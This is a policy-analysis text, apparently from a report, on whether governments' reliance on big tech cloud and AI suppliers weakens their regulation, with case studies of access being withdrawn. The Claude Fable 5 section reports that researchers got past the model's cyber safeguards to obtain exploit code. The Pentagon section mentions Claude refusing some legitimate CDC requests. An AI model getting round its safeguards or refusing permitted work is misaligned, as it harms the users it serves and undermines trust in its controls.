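In the United States, Congress had passed no comparable law, so researchers have studied how legislators talk about AI. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, examined six Senate hearings on the "Oversight of AI" from 2023 and 2024, with about 15 hours of testimony. Leach grouped passages of one to six lines into themes and looked for ideas that both industry witnesses and senators expressed. Three stood out:

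- AI will bring enormous benefits.
- Nobody can stop its development.
- American companies must lead so that American values prevail.

The first theme has the best evidence. OpenAI's Sam Altman told senators that AI might one day help cure cancer, but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. He also dismissed a pause in AI development, saying it was not going to happen, although two witnesses at that hearing, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, had signed a letter calling for one.

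It is harder to show that the senators got these ideas from industry. Leach quotes an Nvidia executive saying that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke before the executive, at the first hearing rather than the third. The study also had a single coder and doesn't report how often each theme came up.

Whether most of the witnesses came from industry depends on who counts as industry. Leach counts ten of sixteen, but the appendix lists 21 witnesses, eight of them simply as "tech industry". Others combined industry with academic work or had left industry. Only one, Microsoft's president Brad Smith, was then an executive at one of the five large technology firms, so the hearings can't show whether supplying governments with cloud services makes a witness more persuasive.

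The companies also gave senators conflicting advice. Altman proposed a licensing agency for powerful models, while IBM's Christina Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses, not for the technology itself. Believing that AI was inevitable did not stop Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley from proposing strict regulation. They published a plan for licensing in September 2023, but Congress never passed it.

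### Experts on corporate influence

In *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing in the policy process?* (2025), Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh extend the political scientist John Kingdon's theory that policy changes when a recognised problem, a workable solution and a favourable political moment come together. They add technology as a fourth element and use generative AI as their case. They argue that wealth and ownership of digital infrastructure allow large technology firms to act on all four elements. These firms build the technology, warn about its dangers, propose remedies and lobby for them.

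Of the academic studies, this one bears most directly on the claim that combining roles increases a company's power. It explains how the advantage might work, but it does not compare cloud suppliers with equally rich companies that lack a cloud business, such as Apple.

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how companies might capture American regulation. The experts worried most about an absence of rules, weak rules, or rules that favoured some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems officials pay attention to. Thirteen mentioned advocacy and ten mentioned influence over academic research. Nine described companies controlling the information officials receive, seven mentioned the companies' prestige, and seven mentioned their influence on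 the media.

Government dependence on a supplier was not among these six common answers. The interviews took place before federal agencies could buy leading models for a dollar, so experts might answer differently now. The numbers show how many people mentioned each method, which is weak evidence of how often it works. Controlling information is probably the most worrying of the six for safety, because a regulator that relies on a developer to disclose a dangerous capability may find out too late.

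### Advisers who sell cloud services

Common Wealth's *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026), a report from a left-wing British think tank, uses policy documents to argue that the companies and the state strengthen each other but also come into conflict. Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, chaired a national commission on AI formed in 2018, whose members included executives from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The commission warned that China could overtake the United States and called for large public investment. Common Wealth says competition with China is the companies' standard argument against regulation, and that they used it at a congressional hearing in 2020.

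A later task force, which included current and former Google employees, recommended in 2023 that the government give researchers more access to commercial clouds. It cited a health research programme that already used Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's clouds. This example does little to support the theory under test, that cloud business brings the companies influence over policy, because here their influence may have brought them more cloud business.

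Common Wealth also sees the companies' influence on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella had suggested regulating applications, and the order did not make developers disclose their training data. But it required developers to tell the government about very large training runs and the results of safety tests. It also proposed that cloud companies report foreign customers who trained powerful models. These measures applied to the production of models and to the cloud business itself, so Microsoft got less than Common Wealth implies.

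### Officials who cite what the companies supply

Companies and governments have sometimes openly cited cloud services, models or investment as a reason for lighter rules. OpenAI came close to offering a trade in March 2025, when it proposed relief from state AI laws for companies that voluntarily worked with the federal government and shared their models. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ban on enforcing state AI laws, but in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

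The Trump administration's AI Action Plan also told the Federal Trade Commission to check whether investigations begun under Biden held back AI innovation. But in 2026 the commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic legal demands for information about safety incidents and privacy, although both companies had sold AI to federal agencies. The government also temporarily halted the release of an Anthropic model over cybersecurity concerns.

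European examples mostly concern investment. In an email to the Commission, Microsoft called faster permits for data centres a "strategic priority", and LobbyControl expects the EU to loosen environmental rules for data centres. In January 2025, British ministers, who wanted regulators to do more for growth, replaced the chair of the competition authority with a former head of Amazon's UK business. Days after negotiators agreed on the AI Act, President Macron warned that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced.

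In May 2023, Altman made the most direct threat to withdraw a service, saying that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. He took it back within days, and the law still imposed duties on developers.

No official in these cases says that a ministry's existing cloud contract was a reason to weaken a rule. Officials talk about future data centres, economic growth and national AI companies, which fits Lindblom's and Block's theories about investors better than the idea of lock-in. The lack of such statements is only weak evidence against lock-in, because a minister who feared losing a service would have good reason not to write it down.

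### When the company is right

A company can get the law it asked for because its argument was good. OpenAI reasonably argued that a model able to write both poems and medical advice doesn't fit a law that classifies systems by use. Carpenter and Moss define capture as requiring a shift away from the public interest, so matching a company's request to a clause in the law is only the first step in proving capture.

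Researchers could look for requests that suppliers and other companies both made, and check whether the suppliers did better when both groups' arguments and spending were similar. They could also read officials' notes from before and after a meeting with a company. Neither the studies of Congress nor the campaign groups' work on the Omnibus does this. In the AI Act negotiations, being a supplier doesn't obviously explain which companies got what they wanted. Microsoft got much of what it wanted, but so did OpenAI, which supplied few governments at the time.

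OpenAI is lobbying for protection from antitrust law when competitors share information, and this request is hard to judge. Frontier developers might need the protection to warn each other about a dangerous capability, or to agree not to train a more powerful model until they have adequate safeguards. But it could also help them coordinate prices or keep out newcomers. Legislators could limit the protection to safety information and require a regulator to attend the meetings. OpenAI's safety argument would be easier to believe if it supported those conditions.

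## Case reports of access withdrawn or refused

There is no documented case of a company cutting off a government's cloud services or AI models to stop a regulation. Companies have withheld consumer services because of laws they opposed, and Microsoft has cut off part of its service to a military customer over how the customer used it. The United States went further than any company has when it barred foreigners from two of the world's most capable AI models in June 2026. These cases are the best evidence of how a withdrawal might happen and whether a company or its home state would cause it.

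| Case | Who decided | What stopped | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | US government; Anthropic extended the shutdown to everyone | Both models, worldwide | Back after 19 days, with conditions |
| International Criminal Court, 2025 | US government imposed sanctions; Microsoft's part is disputed | The chief prosecutor's email account | The court chose German software |
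| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | Anthropic refused two uses; the Pentagon banned its products | Claude in defence work | Still in court |
| Israeli military unit, 2025 | Microsoft | Some cloud storage and AI services | The unit reportedly moved its data |
| Australia, 2021 | Facebook | News on Facebook | Back after eight days, with the law amended |
| Canada, since 2023 | Meta | News on Facebook and Instagram | Meta still blocks news |
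| EU, since 2024 | Apple | Apple's AI and some other features | Apple released some of them later |

### The June 2026 order on Claude

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against such use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defending computer systems.

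Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Its letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone within hours. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* reports that it also asked Amazon to revoke access on its cloud for "all users in all regions". Anthropic's older models kept working.

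The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could write the same code. But David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the method made a cyber weapon work and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a White House official called the order a "last resort" after hours of pleading with the company.

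The order's legal basis is plausible but untested. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that the Commerce Department can require an export licence immediately by sending a company a letter, without consulting the public. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The law most clearly covers a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, which ordinary users never receive. It is much less clear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access.

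Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders and cloud suppliers, and it also makes competing models. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the order. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control agency, would not confirm this to Congress. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own assessment, according to S&P Global (2026). The shutdown threatened the value of Amazon's shares in Anthropic and its sales of Claude, so rivalry is a poor explanation for Amazon's report. Still, officials were hearing about a weakness of Anthropic's from a company with three interests in Anthropic.

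The order is also the clearest example so far of a government halting a frontier model because it believed the model was dangerous. Dependence did not prevent the halt, although it caused fairly little disruption because customers could go back to an older version. Anthropic itself says that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. If the flaw had been as serious as Sacks believed, a months-long process would have been far too slow.

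### Allies without access

Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The EU also had to negotiate with the White House, since Anthropic could not restore access on its own.

Reports differ on what the EU lost. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes an offer of access to Mythos that the EU had negotiated for weeks and lost within days. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO among the organisations the order cut off, but also reports that the agency was still negotiating for access at the time.

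Some accounts of the damage seem exaggerated. IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026) reports severe disruption to European research, and France's research minister warned of harm to mathematics and the sciences. But Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few laboratories can have built much of their work around it. The loss probably mattered more to people who protect computer networks. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the ban hampered defensive work (Baran, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026).

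Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* that the European Commission said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners". The Commission also took the episode as a reason to strengthen Europe's own technology. The ban did not stop it from fining Google in July, though the Commission had long been preparing those decisions.

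On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, at the price of refusing more harmless requests. Baran reports that the company also agreed to:

- look for security risks and report them to the government
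- work with the government on how it releases current and future models
- disclose any malicious use of Fable or Mythos

The Commerce Department kept the right to restore the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal". OpenAI had already limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models at the government's request.

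Using this power has drawbacks for the United States. A technology industry source told Axios in *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if Washington could disable it. This may be one reason the ban lasted less than three weeks. Even so, at the €20 million a day used in the earlier illustrative decision rule, 19 days without a service would cost €380 million, though a ministry that could use an older Claude model would lose far less.

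### The Criminal Court prosecutor's email

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court, which had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The first person sanctioned was the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. American companies generally may not provide services to sanctioned people. The Associated Press reported in May that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

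Microsoft disputes part of this. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. A spokesperson said Microsoft had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the official. Both versions could be accurate, since Microsoft could have kept serving the court while one official's account was disconnected. It is still unclear who disconnected the account and whether the court had any real choice.

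Microsoft later told The New York Times that it had changed its policies to protect customers in similar situations. Four of the court's judges kept their email accounts when the United States sanctioned them in June 2025. The same kind of sanction had different results within months, which suggests that a supplier has some freedom in how it responds. Computer Weekly reports that the court nevertheless decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German product based on open-source programs.

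Foreign sanctions can also lead an American supplier to withdraw service. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU sanctioned Nayara. Nayara sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them. EU sanctions could disrupt a company in India because Microsoft does so much business in Europe.

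### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military used Claude.

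In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in the second. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers. He threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger national security, if it did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. More than an hour before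 the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. Anthropic was the first American company to receive one, according to Chatham House. He used two different statutes, so there are two court cases:

- In California, a federal judge ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The judge found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment, and that the designation was arbitrary.
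- In Washington, a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority saw "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant under this statute.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018. The court had not decided on the request by late November.

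The California judge stressed that Anthropic has no access to a model once the military has installed it, while the appeals court accepted the Pentagon's fear that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse certain tasks. Both could be right, because a company that can't change an installed model can still train the next version differently. A milder form of this problem had already occurred in 2025, when the ordinary commercial Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and the California court found no evidence that the agency suspected bad faith.

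Anthropic refused to allow two new uses of Claude, and the government then stopped buying. Anthropic did not cut off any service. The Pentagon can continue removing Claude from its systems, but the appeals court's ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using it. The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, about 2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The greater danger to the company was Hegseth's attempt to ban every defence contractor from doing any business with it, which the California judge found unlawful.

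These events are evidence against a simple version of structural power, in which a government treats a supplier gently because it needs the product. The US government plainly wanted Claude. The Pentagon kept negotiating after the ban, and Anthropic engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos. But the government had other suppliers, and it could threaten Anthropic with much more than the loss of one contract because the company is based in the US. A small country with a single supplier would have been in a much weaker position.

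People who want democratic control over technology can reasonably take either side. An elected government should not need a company's permission for lawful military operations. But Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear losing the safeguard of soldiers who can refuse to join a coup, and a supplier that refuses some uses may partly replace it. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 17 former officials argue that the designation will discourage other developers from building in safeguards. Congress could settle the question by deciding which military uses of AI are lawful, rather than leaving it to one company's contract.

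### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian and two Israeli partners, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Israel's Unit 8200 was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. Much of the material was stored in the Netherlands. Microsoft's terms forbid the use of its services for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft employees had been protesting for months against the company's work for the Israeli military.

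Microsoft hired a law firm to investigate a newspaper's report. On 25 September Brad Smith announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft relied on its own business records, which supported parts of the report, and did not look at the customer's data. It continued other work for the Israeli government, including cybersecurity.

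This is the clearest example of a large technology firm choosing to withdraw cloud services from a government body. No law or regulation was involved. The withdrawal may not have hurt the unit much. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article.

Governments can try to prevent suppliers from withdrawing access by forbidding it in the contract. Israel's main cloud contract with Google and Amazon reportedly bars them from restricting its use of their services, even if that use breaks their ordinary terms. Such a clause protects the customer if the supplier wants to withdraw for ethical or commercial reasons, but it would give a foreign government little protection if the US government ordered the supplier to stop.

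### News blocks in Australia and Canada

Facebook came closest to using a shutdown to change a law. In early 2021 Australia was about to pass a law that could make Google and Facebook pay publishers for news. Google threatened to withdraw its search engine but then signed deals with publishers. Facebook blocked all news on its platform in Australia on 18 February.

The block also removed the pages of state health departments, fire services, charities and the national weather bureau, a few days before Australia began vaccinating people against Covid-19. Facebook called this a mistake. In 2022 The Wall Street Journal reported whistleblowers' allegations that the company had deliberately made the block too broad to gain leverage in the negotiations. Facebook denied the allegations.

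The government agreed to amendments on 23 February, and Facebook restored news three days later. Under the amendments, a minister had to consider a platform's existing deals with publishers before applying the law to it, and had to give it a month's notice. Australia has never formally applied the law to Facebook or Google, but both companies signed deals with publishers, reportedly worth about A$200 million a year in total, so publishers got much of what the law was meant to achieve. Meta announced in March 2024 that it would not renew its deals. Australia responded that December by proposing a charge on large platforms that do not pay for news.

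Meta was less successful in Canada. Parliament passed a similar law in June 2023, and Meta began blocking news on Facebook and Instagram on 1 August. Later that month, wildfires forced tens of thousands of people from their homes. The government asked Meta to lift the block so that people could share local reports, but Meta refused. Google accepted a deal worth C$100 million a year. Meta pays nothing because the law covers only platforms that carry news.

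Canada chose not to repeal the law to end the block, a decision that hurt Canadian news outlets. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at two Canadian universities, estimated in 2024 that the outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram. The federal government had stopped advertising on the two services, which cost Meta about C$10 million a year. That is a tiny sum for Meta and shows how little leverage a mid-sized customer can have.

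Neither government was paying for what Meta cut off. But many public bodies relied on Facebook to reach people in an emergency, so Australia discovered a dependence that no procurement record would have shown. Meta also had little to lose, because news made up a small part of what people saw on Facebook, whereas a cloud provider that withdrew from a government would lose paying customers and frighten others.

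### AI features withheld from Europeans

In June 2024 Apple announced that it would delay three features in the EU: its Apple Intelligence AI tools, control of an iPhone from a computer, and improved screen sharing. It cited the Digital Markets Act and argued that opening these features to competitors' products could put users' privacy and security at risk. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, called this an open admission that the features would limit competition.

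Apple Intelligence reached iPhones in the EU at the end of March 2025, about five months after its American launch. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) may not be the only reason for the delay, because the same update added French, German, Italian and Spanish. In September 2025 Apple withheld a feature that translates conversations through its earphones, again because of the DMA, but released it in the EU that December. At the end of 2025, users in the EU still could not control their iPhones from a computer.

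It is hard to tell whether Apple was complying with the DMA or putting pressure on legislators. A company that must open a feature to competitors may need more time to make it secure, but Apple also publicly called for the EU to repeal the law in September 2025. If Apple delayed features partly to turn users against the DMA, it has not worked so far, since the Commission has kept the law and continued to enforce it.

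These delays did governments almost no harm, since no public service relied on the missing features. The threat could become more serious as AI systems improve. If European hospitals or network defenders got each new model six months after everyone else, voters and ministers might blame the regulation, even if the company had delayed the release for its own reasons.

### Weaknesses in encryption

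A company can also hold knowledge that governments need. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government before the public, and they are keeping the methods and the names of the affected algorithms secret. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

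Secrecy is sensible here because a detailed announcement would help attackers before anyone could replace the vulnerable systems. There is also no sign that either company asked for anything in return. But for some time the two companies knew something about the security of government communications that most governments did not. Britain's cybersecurity agency learned about the discovery from the United States, according to The Record, so an ally's access to such knowledge depends on Washington.

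A law that requires developers to report such discoveries could reduce this dependence, but only in a country with authority over the developers. Other countries would need an agreement with the United States or researchers able to make the discoveries themselves. Either would be difficult if the discovery depends on a model its developer has not released.

### How likely is a withdrawal?

These cases show that states and companies can cut off access, sometimes within hours. They do not show how often this happens, because withdrawals make news and the thousands of cloud contracts that continue as normal go unreported. They also cannot show how often a minister dropped a proposal for fear of a supplier's reaction, since a supplier does not have to withdraw access if the threat of doing so is enough.

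The absence of any case in which a company cut off a government to stop a regulation is still useful evidence. If governments have adopted n regulations that their cloud suppliers strongly opposed, and the chance of a withdrawal was p each time, the probability of seeing no withdrawals is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is at least 5% only if p is no more than about 3/n. With 50 such regulations, p could be as high as about 6%, so the 5% in the earlier decision rule would remain possible. With 200, p could be no higher than about 1.5%.

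Nobody has counted these regulations, and the calculation treats them as a fair sample, which they probably are not. Governments that thought a withdrawal likely may have given up before passing anything, which would leave mostly the safer cases in the sample. The true risk for the most dependent governments could therefore be higher than calculated.

The companies have a commercial incentive to keep supplying foreign customers. OpenAI threatened to leave Europe in 2023 but dropped the threat within days. An order from Washington seems the greater risk for foreign governments. The June order made no exception for allies, and the supplier could do little except obey and negotiate. Dropping a regulation to please Microsoft or Anthropic would not protect a European government from such an order, though dropping it to please the White House might.

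## Comparisons between governments and with AT&T

If reliance on a supplier weakens regulation, the governments that rely most on the large technology firms should regulate them least. The United States doesn't fit this prediction. Its armed forces and agencies are probably these firms' biggest government customer, yet American courts and agencies have imposed some of the heaviest penalties on them. Canada gave up a tax on the firms in 2025, which seems to fit better, but it did so after a threat from the US government, not from a supplier.

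### Four governments

The reliance column is the weakest part of this table, because no two governments publish the same measure.

| | Reliance on these suppliers | Platform and AI rules adopted | Enforcement since 2025 | Rules dropped or delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AWS and Azure are the largest clouds; no total for public bodies | DMA, DSA, AI Act | DMA fines of €1.59 billion; €2.95 billion fine on Google under older competition law; €120 million DSA fine on X | High-risk AI duties delayed; AI liability proposal withdrawn |
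| UK | 95% of some 1,100 public bodies buy hyperscale cloud | Digital markets act, Online Safety Act, digital services tax | Google and Apple designated; Microsoft proposed | Cloud investigations not opened; AI bill deferred |
| US | Four firms share the Pentagon's cloud contract; 3.4 million people can use AI through federal deals | No federal platform or frontier AI law; some state AI laws | Court orders against Google; $2.5 billion Amazon settlement | 2023 AI order revoked; demand that Google sell its AI stakes dropped |
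| Canada | Federal agreements with AWS, Microsoft and Google; no spending total | Online News Act | Competition case over Google's advertising tools, filed in late 2024 | Digital services tax withdrawn; AI bill lapsed |

The EU has the most rules and has issued the most fines. It may also be a little less dependent than Britain, which would fit the theory. But its market is much larger than Britain's or Canada's, and that could explain the difference equally well.

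### European fines and American tariffs

The Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the DMA in April 2025. Google's €890 million penalty in July 2026 consisted of €460 million for the search case and €430 million for the app store case, according to Keating's *EU issues rash of competition fines against US tech giants*. In December 2025, Elon Musk's social network X received the first fine under the DSA, €120 million, partly for misleading users about which accounts it had verified. Later that month, the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the country.

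President Trump's main tool is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US government investigate foreign trade practices it considers unfair and respond with tariffs. Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026) reports that the Commission fined Google while the US was preparing new tariffs to replace expiring ones. Trump demanded that the EU cancel its fines and promised "significant tariffs", according to Radio Svoboda's *Трамп пригрозил ЕС новыми пошлинами после миллиардного штрафа Google*. The next day he announced a Section 301 investigation (CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026)).

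iPress.ua's *Трамп знову посилює торговельні погрози. Цього разу Європа не ведеться*, a Ukrainian version of a Politico report, quotes an American trade official in August as planning to begin the investigation "soon". It had apparently not formally opened by the end of November, when an opinion article, Townhall's *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026), was still urging Trump to open it. European officials had meanwhile chosen to stall. The Supreme Court had struck down Trump's broadest tariffs, and they hoped the midterm elections would weaken him.

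The tariff threat is much larger than the fines. In a 2025 deal at Turnberry in Scotland, the United States agreed to cap tariffs on most European goods at 15%. On 23 July 2026 it set a 10% tariff, so it could add five percentage points without exceeding the cap. The EU sells the United States roughly €500 billion of goods a year, so five more points would add about €25 billion in duties, 28 times the Google fine. American importers would pay the duties, but European exporters would lose sales or have to cut their prices.

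Trade pressure has had a limited effect on European decisions. In September 2025 the Commission delayed a €2.95 billion fine on Google's advertising business after its trade commissioner objected, according to Reuters. It imposed the fine four days later. The EU also promised in 2025 not to charge American companies "network usage fees" for the traffic they send over European telecoms networks. Townhall complains that members of the European Parliament were considering such fees again in November 2026.

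Small fines could also be a sign of restraint. Alphabet had revenue of about $403 billion in 2025, so the DMA's 10% ceiling would have allowed a fine of about $40 billion, forty times the actual fine of about $1 billion. The Green legislator Alexandra Geese compared the actual fine to a fare-dodger's fine that costs less than the ticket. Keating also reports criticism that the Commission had still not decided a case about Google's use of journalism in AI summaries. But fines are often small when a law is new and companies can reasonably dispute what it requires, so their size alone doesn't prove that regulators feared Washington.

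### Britain's cloud decision

In July 2025 the inquiry group that had studied Britain's cloud market recommended that the CMA prioritize investigating AWS and Microsoft for strategic market status. On 31 March 2026 the CMA's board instead accepted voluntary steps from both companies and opened an investigation of Microsoft's business software (CMA, *Actions on cloud and business software*, 2026).

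AWS and Microsoft promised to:

- waive exit charges for at least 180 days when a customer moves even one service (the old limits were 90 days at AWS and 60 at Microsoft)
- charge customers who use several clouds no more than cost for moving data between them
- connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's
- give customers and competitors a clear way to request technical information and features

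These steps would help customers who want to use two clouds at once more than they would help a public body that wants to leave its provider. In the illustrative migration budget, data-transfer charges were less than 1% of the cost of switching. The French provider OVHcloud told the CMA that technical differences between clouds were "the most important obstacle" to switching (Kirkwood, 2026, *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*). The board found no material progress on Microsoft's higher software prices for customers of competing clouds, which was one reason for the new investigation.

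Steptoe's *UK Competition And Markets Authority Accepts Voluntary Commitments* (2026) calls the settlement exceptional because it came before any formal investigation of the two cloud providers under the new regime. The law firm also cites staffing as a reason for the CMA's restraint, since the agency had lost 20% to 30% of its antitrust and cartel staff. Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions* (2026) asks whether the agency is using its new powers enough.

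According to its paper, the board considered the government's instruction to use the powers in ways that support growth, the government's plan for wider use of AI, and whether action abroad could solve British problems. Both companies agreed to extend some future EU standards to British customers. The CMA's chair, Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's UK business, did not take part in the decision. The board left questions about dependence on foreign technology to ministers.

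The stated reasons don't include fear of losing public cloud services. The CMA's decision to investigate Microsoft's office and login software is stronger evidence against this explanation, because public bodies would find that software very hard to replace. If dependence were holding the agency back, it should have been most cautious there.

The cloud case remains open in a weaker form. CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026) records that the regulator thought in October that the companies could do more, and asked in November for evidence about two technical obstacles: the system that controls who may use each service, and Kubernetes, software for running applications across many machines. Macfarlanes' *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026) adds that the CMA could still open a full cloud investigation. If the CMA designates Microsoft's business software, it also plans to treat cloud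 computing as an "adjacent activity", which would let it act on the software prices without designating Azure.

### Britain's missing AI bill

In 2024 the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay close to the Trump administration and feared making Britain less attractive to AI companies. The government had not introduced a bill by September 2026, when parliament's human rights committee called for one, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. A Labour backbencher had proposed a bill to ban superintelligent AI, but backbenchers' bills rarely become law.

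Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in 2026, wants an international agreement first (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). He plans to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out its aims: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers report risks and incidents, independent experts check their work, and AI serves the public good. For now, Burnham is asking developers for this openness. According to Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026), the government can't agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should address.

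Starting with an agreement makes some sense because Britain can't inspect a model trained in California unless its developer or the US government cooperates. But the US government seems unlikely to agree soon. Trump has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, came closest to saying that dependence influences British policy. Britain's AI Security Institute has special access to American models for testing, and Hughes reports in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* that Jones said this is "partly why" the government wants to stay in step with the United States. Without that access, Britain would know less about dangerous models when it needed to judge them. Jones didn't think this justified inaction,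 and wanted Britain to join more than 20 countries backing a Norwegian and Finnish proposal for global rules. Despite relying on this access, British officials have also threatened developers with a law if they do not give the country full visibility of new models.

### Canada's tax

Canada passed a digital services tax in 2024. It charged large companies 3% of the revenue above C$20 million that they earned from Canadian users through online marketplaces, advertising, social media and user data. The tax applied to revenue from 2022 onward, so the first payment, due on 30 June 2025, covered several years. American companies expected to pay about US$2 billion.

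On 27 June Trump ended trade talks with Canada because of the tax. Two days later Canada announced it would withdraw the tax, and the talks resumed. Parliament's budget officer had expected the tax to raise C$7.2 billion over five years. The concession gained Canada little, because Trump raised tariffs on many Canadian goods to 35% on 1 August and broke off talks again in October over a television advertisement.

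Meta has blocked news in Canada since 2023 because of the Online News Act, but the Canadian government has kept the law. In its other dispute with these companies, it gave in to pressure from the US government within a weekend. The stakes were very different, because about three-quarters of Canada's goods exports go to the United States and no single online service matters as much to its economy.

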